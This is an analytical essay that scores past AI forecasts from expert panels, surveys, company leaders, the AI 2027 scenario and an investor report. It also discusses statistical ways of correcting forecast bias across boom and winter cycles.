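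The panel also underestimated adoption, though by less. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. This is one of the fairest tests of the panel's forecasts, because the deadline had passed and an error in either direction would have been visible. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026.

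Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Cotra's forecast for December 2026, which also includes xAI, was $110 billion, and that is probably too low as well. But Todd's median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which Todd now thinks may have been too optimistic.

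Todd scored the panel's forecasts before many of their deadlines, which biases the results towards underestimates of progress, but early scoring can't explain how far the forecasts missed on benchmarks.

Broad questions are harder to score. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, shortens years of research to days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer cures. A reader objected that the panel's answers do not support this summary. Even if they do, the scenario has four parts, and it may come true in mathematics long before it does in medicine.

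### Forecasts about new mathematics

Forecasts since 2012 have underestimated AI progress most in mathematical research. The panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that opinions about 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

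AI met the condition in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes problem. In November it helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). That made two of the seven problems in three months. The panel's 10% forecast for 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

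AI researchers did no better in surveys. AI Impacts ran another survey in late 2024, with 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. The earlier surveys had asked when AI would prove new theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals, which is a slightly easier task.

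| Survey | Milestone | Median date | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | about −40 |
| 2022 | Theorems worthy of top journals | 2037 | about −11 |
| Late 2024 | Unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | −28 |

The errors for theorems are based on AI reaching the milestone in 2026, when it helped to settle the larger problems and the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists these results among the reasons people will probably remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed. If AI proved a good enough theorem before then, the researchers underestimated progress by more.

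Between 2016 and 2022, researchers moved their forecast for such theorems 29 years earlier, the largest such shift for any milestone on the list. This revision, made during a boom, was in the right direction but too small. The error of −40 years is larger in magnitude than Simon's error of +30 years on chess.

Todd gave only a 7% chance of a Millennium result by December 2027, despite expecting faster progress than most. Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly, and had thought that finding new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. Cotra was about 80% confident, for each of five tasks, that AI would still be unable to do it at the end of 2026. One task was to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That forecast now looks wrong, although some of the best-known results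 of 2026 built on human strategies.

### How forecasts moved with events

Forecasts of human-level AI have no known errors yet, but the way they change gives some idea of what drives them.

| When experts answered | Median date for an even chance of human-level AI | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | about 27 to 38 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
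| Spring 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

The three middle rows use the same question. The 2012–13 survey and the 2026 panel questioned different groups of people and defined their milestones differently, so small differences between those rows and the rest mean little. The panel's question covered only non-physical work and set a limit on cost. It asked when most panel members would agree that such AI existed, assuming they would agree before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of that.

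The median date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, while investors put billions of dollars into AI. It moved by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that chance could not explain the change. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest. Only 15% of those invited took part in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, though most groups responded at similar rates. Researchers seem to have reacted to a product they could use, and hardly at all to years of investment.

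The expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but the expected dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. It is hard to see why human-level AI should come so much sooner if most of the individual abilities come at about the same time as before. The respondents may have had better reasons for the small change in the task dates than for the large change in the date of human-level AI.

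The dates for automating every occupation changed even more, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Since occupations consist of tasks, these dates should be close to the dates for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues could not explain why the occupation dates have been more than sixty years later in every survey.

Metaculus forecasts have also moved back and forth. Alexander describes a question about a fairly undemanding version of general AI, which would have to pass a college admission test, play video games and convince human judges. The forecast date started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, and fell again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on its model PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed it.

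Some users said the PaLM paper had removed their doubts about whether larger models would keep improving, although earlier research had predicted that result. Moving a forecast date two decades earlier and then most of the way back looks like the overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues found among stock analysts. In the benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022, forecasters instead reacted too little to a trend. Both errors occurred in the same boom. The stock market evidence and the economists' growth forecasts together would suggest this pattern, with overreaction for distant targets and underreaction for near ones.

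Metaculus users stake no money, so the dates they forecast are not market prices, and the site gives more weight to users who have forecast well before. A long record of real-money prices on the same questions would be a valuable check, because bettors who follow a passing mood lose money. Nobody seems to have published such a record for human-level AI, and the scored forecasting exercises on AI benchmarks have mostly used surveys, points or prizes.

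The panel's revisions were smaller. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among members who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

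The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did. On some questions they now expect AI sooner than the experts do, with a median date of 2047 for human-level AI against the experts' 2050. In the 2022 tournament they had been more sceptical than the experts and less accurate about AI.

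## What company leaders and scenario writers predicted

Company leaders seldom join forecasting tournaments, but they often name dates in interviews. They have money at stake in what listeners believe, while scenario writers have their reputations at stake. Both groups have made bolder forecasts than most survey respondents, so if a funding boom makes anyone overshoot, it should be them.

### Ninety percent of the code

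In an interview on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't say whose code he meant.

| Period | Whose code | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits |
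| October 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 90% |
| January to March 2026 | Companies generally | 27.4% |
| April to June 2026 | Companies generally | 51.9% |

The figures for early 2025 and May 2026 come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the October estimate comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). Infobae reported the September 2026 figure from Anthropic's securities filing. For companies generally, DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) averages self-reports from developers at more than 400 companies.

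If Anthropic's share crossed 90% between May and September 2026, it took 14 to 18 months, not the three to six Amodei predicted. His forecast was therefore 8 to 12 months too early, counting from the end of his range. Redwood, which judged in October 2025 that the forecast had failed, expected it to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. That estimate was closer, but probably still a little too early.

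For the industry as a whole, the forecast was at least nine months too early, because the share was still near half in June 2026. The survey is a rough measure, since developers whose employers want them to use AI have a reason to exaggerate. DX also treats the answers as estimates of how much work developers hand over to AI, not as counts of lines of code.

Amodei was slow to concede that his prediction had missed. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added "on many teams". According to Redwood, it was true of a minority of teams. Redwood acknowledged that the AI-written share would be closer to 90% if one counted all useful code, including single-use scripts, which most listeners would not have counted.

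Redwood also guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. Simon's generation made a similar mistake about chess, expecting a milestone to mean more than it did.

### Other dated forecasts

In late 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI has since found some famous proofs before any mathematician did, but there is no agreement that it surpasses the best people at everything, so his forecast is now about 11 months overdue. His date has also moved to the end of 2026, which a table in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives as his forecast for AGI.

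Sam Altman made a more careful forecast in *Reflections*, a blog post of January 2025. He wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Coding agents spread fast that year, and by September Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Agents for everyday errands struggled to find users. Altman's forecast was roughly right for software and premature for most other work, though it is hard to call wrong because he said only that this might happen. He has also acknowledged that he may have overestimated how fast AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs, according to Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going*.

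Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, made the best-known failed forecast of the present boom. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. By 2021 programs had matched specialists on some narrow tasks, such as finding cancer on mammograms, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists. His advice about training was clearly wrong, but his claim about the technology is harder to score because he didn't specify which scans or which parts of the job he meant.

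Some forecasts by prominent people came true. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the coming wave of AI results in mathematics when almost nobody else did, and that the critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". In the March 2025 interview, Amodei also said that Anthropic's models might reach ASL-3 that year. ASL-3 is the company's name for a level of risk at which a model could help an unskilled person make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic did put a model in that category in 2025, although the company itself defines the category and decides when a model belongs there.

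The boldest forecasts are not due yet. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027", and Altman expects AGI before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which would be by January 2027 at the latest.

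### Were the leaders only slightly too optimistic?

Todd found that company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though only by a little, and suggests allowing six to 18 months for something a leader says will happen in six.

| Forecast | Made | Latest date given | Error in months | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, AI smarter than any person | Late 2024 | December 2025 | +11 so far | About 1.9 so far |
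| Amodei, 90% of Anthropic's code | March 2025 | September 2025 | +8 to +12 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Amodei, 90% of all companies' code | March 2025 | September 2025 | At least +9 | At least 2.5 |
| Amodei, a model at ASL-3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | None | 1.0 or less |

Todd's correction barely works for Amodei's forecast about Anthropic, because 18 months from March 2025 is September 2026. It probably fails for companies generally, because their share of AI-written code would have had to rise from 52% to 90% in one summer.

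Errors like these are small in years but large relative to the time forecast. A year is far less than Simon's thirty-year error about chess, but Simon waited four times as long as he had forecast, and Amodei waited up to three times as long. If leaders' five-year forecasts are wrong by Amodei's factor, they will be up to ten years too early. Todd's finding covers only short-term forecasts, and leaders' errors may not stay at a few months over longer horizons.

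The difference between company leaders and other forecasters could come partly from what each group was forecasting. Experts and superforecasters underestimated progress most on benchmarks and mathematics, while the leaders' clearest misses were about how widely people would use AI, where the expert panel's error was much smaller. Nobody has asked the leaders and the panel the same list of questions.

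### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes in detail how AI might automate coding early in 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. The scenario contains enough numerical predictions for its accuracy to be scored.

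The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later. AI could arrive decades after the most likely year but not decades before it, which makes the median later. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore expect events to run behind a scenario based on the most likely year more often than ahead of it.

The writers did not expect every detail to come true either. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that a scenario would be too uneventful if it included only the most likely event at each step. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any given month leaves it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

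To score the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, used a multiplier for the pace of progress. A value of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. When a predicted event has happened, the simplest version is

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it took.

In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion in October, after about six months, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. For targets not yet reached, one can compare the gain so far with the predicted gain. In the scenario, scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

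The multiplier can also be used to revise the scenario's dates:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) ÷ pace.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), so the events of January 2027 would move to December 2027, and those of December 2027 to the middle of 2029. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to drop because growth in computing and staff would slow.

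The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less informative than what AI can do, so they averaged over categories. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also gives the mean and median across individual predictions, which are more flattering at 75% and 84%.

Another score is ambiguous because one of their graphs contained an error. The length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by METR, grew 1.04 times as fast as the path they had meant to draw but only 0.66 times as fast as the one they published.

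The prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research scored very low, mainly because the forecasters came to think AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed when writing. One of them explained in a reply at Second Thoughts that they had revised the level of the speedup more than its growth rate.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was more favorable. It found that essentially everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, a one-month delay over about five months. But this overstates the scenario's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

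### How the verdict changed in 2026

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Part of this rise may come from a change in which predictions they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025.

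The scenario's largest numerical overestimate was of public attention to AI, which AI Digest's respondents had also overestimated. The writers also imagined China merging its AI projects and putting all its effort into computing power by mid-2026. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this doesn't seem to have happened. They placed the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, which seems about right.

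The scenario, which many readers dismissed as hype, underestimated the largest AI company's revenue by about 40%. It put that revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, according to Todd.

The writers' own expectations moved back and forth. Their timelines grew longer during 2025, and in 2026 they shortened again.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's date | Lifland's date |
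|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI automates coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | AI automates coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI outperforms the best AI researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The last change followed a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from these figures that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this one measure five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. So at the height of a boom, people well known for short timelines had underestimated AI's effect on research.

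METR is uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that forecasters are changing their minds too fast. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings, but came to suspect that extra computing for experiments explained much of the acceleration. If so, the figure of 1.7 is too high. Tadepalli also argues that fast progress in automating AI research reveals little about other fields, where gathering data may be the bottleneck. That is a good objection to the group's 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028, but it doesn't affect the group's forecast about AI research. It should be clear by the end of 2027 whether the November revision was an overreaction like those stock analysts make.

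### A record kept by investors

A venture-capital firm publishes an annual AI review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, its writers grade each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting each partial hit as half a hit gives a success rate of 57%.

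| Year of forecast | Predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 45% |

Accuracy showed no clear trend as investment grew. With ten or fewer predictions a year, chance could easily move accuracy by 15 points, so the drop in 2025 is weak evidence of a real decline. The investors grade themselves, but they never edit a prediction after publishing it, and they publish a reason for every grade.

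The investors say their misses were mostly right about the direction of events but too early. In 2018 they expected the US–China trade war to reach chip manufacturing within a year, but it took until about 2022. In 2023 they expected someone to spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, the same mistake that Amodei made about 2024. But the format favours misses of this kind, because an event that happens sooner than expected still counts as a hit, and the investors never thought to list the events they would have been too pessimistic about.

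In one clear undershoot, they predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because the robots had no proven market, but investment continued. Although they are investors, their results on investment were among their worst, at 38% across only four predictions.

### Which predictions people remember

The verdict on Amodei's forecast about code depended heavily on who checked it and when. After the six-month deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the forecast, and it gave an F, estimating that AI wrote 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A writer at the technology blog Daring Fireball had set a reminder to check the forecast after a year, "suspecting it would make for a laugh", but then wrote in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that 90% might well be right, or even too low. In the same quarter, DX's developers put the share at 27.4%. By September 2026,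 the forecast was true of Anthropic.

Critics set reminders to check promises that sound absurd, while supporters recall the ones that came true. In the same March interview, Amodei said that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that AI would earn billions of dollars and help people code within five years. That may be true, but he chose which of his old predictions to mention. Reporters are also selective, and on superintelligence they quote Musk far more often than Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, who has called its pursuit "absurd".

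The interview contains at least four forecasts. The first, that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months, was late. The second, that it may write all code in twelve months, had not come true at Anthropic by then. The third, that models might reach ASL-3 within the year, was right. The fourth, made with 70–80% confidence, was that models would be as capable as Nobel Prize winners in two to four years, and it is not due until 2027 to 2029. Only the first became famous. Redwood points out that commentators also tend to drop the "may" from the second, which makes it sound certain.

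A fair sample of predictions needs a selection rule set before the outcomes are known. For example, a researcher could list the heads of the five largest AI companies, collect every dated statement they make in long interviews during one year, and immediately decide whose code or which jobs each statement covers. The researcher would then score each statement on its due date and again a year later. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which assesses a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, does part of this by listing in advance what would change each grade. But it covers only one forecaster, and people still discuss him partly because his essay has aged fairly well.

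Scoring forecasts may also discourage people from making them. Redwood worried that its criticism of Amodei would lead company heads to avoid specific predictions. It asked them for more forecasts with clear terms over the next three to twelve months.

### Why there are no laboratory forecasts from a winter

DeepMind began in 2010, OpenAI in 2015, and Anthropic after its founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. None of them existed during the slump that followed the expert-systems boom. Every dated statement by their leaders therefore comes from one boom, which has not ended, and nobody can compare these statements with what the same people say when money is scarce.

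The AI firms of the 1980s cannot supply the missing forecasts from a funding winter, because after the AI market collapsed, their executives had no reason to tell reporters when machines would match people. The nearest substitute is the self-driving slump, when some executives pushed back their dates while Musk kept promising robotaxis within months.

The next funding winter may leave a similar gap. Companies that run out of money stop giving interviews, and boards replace leaders whose promises have failed. The remaining forecasters would mostly be those with enough money to stay optimistic.

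## How to weight forecasts when so few cycles have been observed

Anyone using an AI forecast in December 2026 has two or three booms to learn from and hardly any scored forecasts made in a winter. The thousands of individual forecasts make this evidence look stronger than it is.

### Sixty forecasts can be worth three

Forecasters in the same boom often miss the same surprises, as superforecasters and experts both did with language models in the 2022 tournament. Statisticians allow for shared errors with the formula

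effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of forecasts and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, every forecast counts in full. If r is 1, sixty forecasts contain no more information than one. With 60 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 60 / 18.7, or about 3.

Collecting more forecasts from the same boom hardly helps. A thousand forecasts with the same correlation, r, are worth 3.3 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/r. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found more generally that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low". Forecasts from other booms help much more. If errors in different booms are independent, six forecasts, each from a different boom, are worth nearly twice as much as sixty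 from one boom.

Nobody knows how strongly AI forecasters' errors are correlated. The errors of the IMF and of private economists had a correlation above 0.9, and at 0.9 sixty forecasts would carry as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Researchers would need data from several booms to estimate the correlation for AI, because within a single boom they cannot tell an error that everyone shares from a lasting bias.

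### How much of an observed bias to correct

Suppose forecasts made in past booms were nine years too early on average. Part of that error may be a lasting effect of booms, and part may be specific to the booms that happened to occur. A cautious forecast user corrects only for the first part, by multiplying the observed bias by

w = v / (v + s/k).

In this formula, v is the variance the user assigned to the true bias before seeing the data, s is the variance in average error between booms, and k is the number of booms. The average over k booms estimates the true bias with an error variance of s/k, so w is v's share of the total variance, v + s/k. The formula assumes normal distributions and a starting guess of no bias.

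If the user's prior standard deviation is three years and the standard deviation between booms is six, v is 9 and s is 36. With two booms, w is 9 / (9 + 18), or one third. The observed overshoot of nine years then justifies adding three years to a new forecast.

| Booms observed | Weight w | Correction for a nine-year overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3 years |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.5 years |
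| 8 | 0.67 | 6 years |
| 16 | 0.80 | 7.2 years |

At two or three booms in seventy years, it would take at least another three centuries to observe sixteen.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the prior. With two booms, a user would correct by only half a year if their prior had a standard deviation of one year, but by six years if it had a standard deviation of six. Two careful people can therefore reach quite different corrections from the same record, so they should state their priors.

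In the example with two booms, the average error in the next boom still has a standard deviation of about 6.5 years after the correction, more than twice the correction. A three-year shift also makes no sense for a two-year forecast, so it is better to correct the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait. If past waits were 2.25 times as long as forecast, a weight of one third gives a factor of 2.25^(1/3), or about 1.3, which turns a ten-year forecast into about thirteen years.

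These weights apply to forecasts made in a new boom. Errors from earlier in the same boom are much better evidence, because whatever is peculiar to that boom affects old and new forecasts alike. With the same variances, a correlation of 0.3 and 60 scored forecasts from the current boom, the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.97. That figure assumes the shared error stays constant throughout the boom, but it has changed during this one. AI researchers' errors were mixed in the 2016 survey and nearly all undershoots in the 2022 survey. A realistic weight is therefore between 0.2 and 0.97, and recent errors should count for more than old ones.

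### When the phase is uncertain

If a forecaster may be in either phase, the natural correction is an average weighted by probability:

correction = p × boom correction + (1 − p) × winter correction,

where p is the probability of a boom. If forecasts need to move three years later in a boom and three years earlier in a winter, and p is 70%, the correction is 2.1 − 0.9, or 1.2 years. But the AI record does not contain enough scored winter forecasts to support a winter correction. Setting it to zero gives 2.1 years.

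*Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching* (Elliott and Timmermann, 2005) develops a fuller version of this idea for economic forecasts, with weights that depend on a hidden state of the economy. *Optimal forecast combination under asymmetric loss and regime-switching* (Monostoriné Grolmusz, 2023) explains that this method requires estimates of the current state and the probability of moving from each state to the others. In AI, forecasters would have only one or two past endings from which to estimate the probability that a boom ends in a given year.

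Two phases, boom and winter, may also be too few. Dovern and Jannsen found that economists underestimated growth in recovery years but had little or no bias in their forecasts for ordinary expansions. A new AI boom may likewise need a different correction from an established one, but splitting the booms would leave even fewer observations of each.

Another reason to be careful about shifting dates is that AI forecasters may be assuming that funding will continue. Dovern and Jannsen point out that economic forecasters may similarly choose to predict what will happen if there is no recession, because nobody expects them to foresee one. Suppose someone expects a milestone in five years if funding continues, and there is a 20% chance of a funding cut that would delay it by ten years. The average wait is then seven years, but the most likely is still five. A forecast of seven years would be wrong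 whether or not the cut happened. It would be better to keep the forecast at five years and add a 20% chance of a ten-year delay.

### Five ways to treat a forecast

| Rule | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Past errors do not predict new ones | Repeats known biases, such as company heads' early dates |
| Flat discount for hype | All forecasters overshoot, in every phase | Makes undershoots worse |
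| Correction by phase | Booms and winters have stable, different biases | Rests on two or three booms and almost no winter forecasts |
| Correction by source and type of target | Each kind of forecaster keeps making the same kind of error | Forecasters learn, and most of the evidence comes from one boom |
| Wider ranges, no shift | The size of errors is predictable but not their direction | Gives up useful information when the direction is known |

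The economists Elliott and Timmermann combined surveys with statistical models, using weights that changed over time, and found that this performed well for a variety of economic variables. According to Monostoriné Grolmusz, their approach was more accurate than re-estimating the weights over a moving window or letting them drift gradually. For AI forecasts, the same approach might mean trusting company heads more in one phase and superforecasters more in another.

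A simple average of forecasts is hard to beat. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, tried many methods on surveys of 14 economic variables, and most did worse than giving every forecaster equal weight. The usual explanation, which *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) attributes to Smith and Wallis, is that estimating weights adds error. If the best weights are nearly equal, this error is larger than the gain in accuracy from using better weights. Sudden changes in the economy probably make the problem worse, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015).

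Complicated weights aren't necessarily better when regimes change. *The economic and statistical value of forecast combinations under regime switching*, a study of US investment returns, found that the best combinations used weights that needed little or no estimation. In *Forecast Combinations*, Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010) used equal weights because they considered their sample, 25 years of quarterly data, too short to estimate better ones. There is far less data for estimating separate weights for AI booms and winters.

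Weights also matter less than one might expect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights must differ surprisingly widely before the gap in their accuracy means much. No set of ordinary weights can correct an error that all the forecasters share. Equal weights on the 2022 forecasts of superforecasters and experts would have given AI a 5.5% chance of the gold medal it later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best possible weights, which put everything on the experts, would have given only 8.6%.

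Shifting the average can fix such an error. Capistrán and Timmermann corrected the average forecast with a fitted line, which requires estimating only two numbers. This improved on the plain average for about half of the 14 variables, especially when they used the correction only if it fitted past data clearly better. Their result supports correcting AI forecasts where a group's bias is well established and leaving other forecasts uncorrected.

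Wider ranges are best when a large error is likely but its direction is unclear. For a yes-or-no question, that usually means a less extreme probability. A user who had raised the 2025 panel's 10% forecast of a Millennium Prize result by 2027 to 25% would have improved their Brier score from 0.81 to 0.56. Had AI failed, the change would have worsened the score from 0.01 to 0.06. Raising the forecast therefore improved the expected score if the true probability was above 17.5%.

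### Does past hype justify a discount today?

Muehlhauser found only one past period when forecasters were widely optimistic about human-level AI, and a single episode gives a weight of 0.2 with the variances used above. This weakens the argument for a flat discount, which is that AI forecasters have promised too much before and today's forecasters are probably doing the same.

Supporters of a discount can best reply that the pattern extends well beyond human-level AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project, the promoters of expert systems, car companies and today's AI company heads all promised something too early. This is a good reason to discount what sellers say, but a weaker reason to discount forecasts because of a boom, since Musk's robotaxi dates were still too early after funding for self-driving cars had collapsed.

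Opponents of a discount can point to forecasters with no commercial interest who have often underestimated progress. In 1963, during the first boom, Claude Shannon warned that people extend trends in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so that "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative" (quoted by Muehlhauser).

The next table shows what would have happened if a user had made each forecast wait 50% longer.

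| Forecast | Original error | Error after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | +30 years | +25 years |
| DARPA, 1983: driving at 80 km/h on roads | +1 year | −2.5 years |
| AI researchers, 2016: theorems worthy of top journals | about −40 years | about −65 years |
| AI researchers, 2022: the same | about −11 years | about −18.5 years |
| Amodei, 2025: 90% of Anthropic's code | +8 to +12 months | +5 to +9 months |

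The discount improves the forecasts by Simon and Amodei, though not nearly enough, and makes the researchers' forecasts much worse. These five cases are not a fair sample, and they leave out predicted events that have not happened yet, such as the end of private car ownership in major US cities, where a discount would have reduced the error. Still, no single discount could have corrected both Amodei and the researchers.

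Discounting forecasts may also count the same evidence twice, because many forecasters know about the failures of the 1960s and may already have lowered their forecasts to account for them.

Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars based on today's forecasts, and some people argue that this is a reason to trust the forecasts more. Sarma and colleagues accept that the spending contains some information, but warn that the companies investing the most often make the boldest forecasts. The forecasts and the spending then reinforce each other and are not independent evidence. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a competitor, even if it doubts that advanced AI is near.

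### When a good record does not carry over

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that users who correct by source could soon be misled if they give extra weight to people who have forecast well before. The forecasters with the best reputations earned them on technical questions, often by taking a steady exponential trend seriously when its implications sounded like science fiction. Nardo expects politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture to matter more from now on, and nobody can forecast what Congress will do or a crisis over Taiwan by extending such a trend.

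Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. He correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and agents. He was also right that by 2023 AI would earn enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. But he expected a larger surge in AI propaganda than occurred, and an internet split into separate ideological zones, which did not happen. He has also said he was probably wrong that AI would change people's political views. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, which was wrong about China merging its AI projects.

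Nardo also notes that *AI 2027* was less precise than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and had two endings, although a team worked on it for months and it covered only about the next two years. Kokotajlo had written the earlier scenario alone during a weekend workshop. *AI 2027* may have been less precise because the questions had become harder, or because the team was more careful about uncertainty.

The general warning is sound, and Sarma and colleagues likewise caution that good calibration in one domain does not guarantee it in another. But the evidence for Nardo's ranking of domains is thin, since it comes mainly from one forecaster's two scenarios. The 2025 expert panel showed the opposite pattern, forecasting AI's use at work and its economic effects much better than benchmarks and mathematics. However, Nardo is describing people who followed technical trends closely, and most of the panel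 did not.

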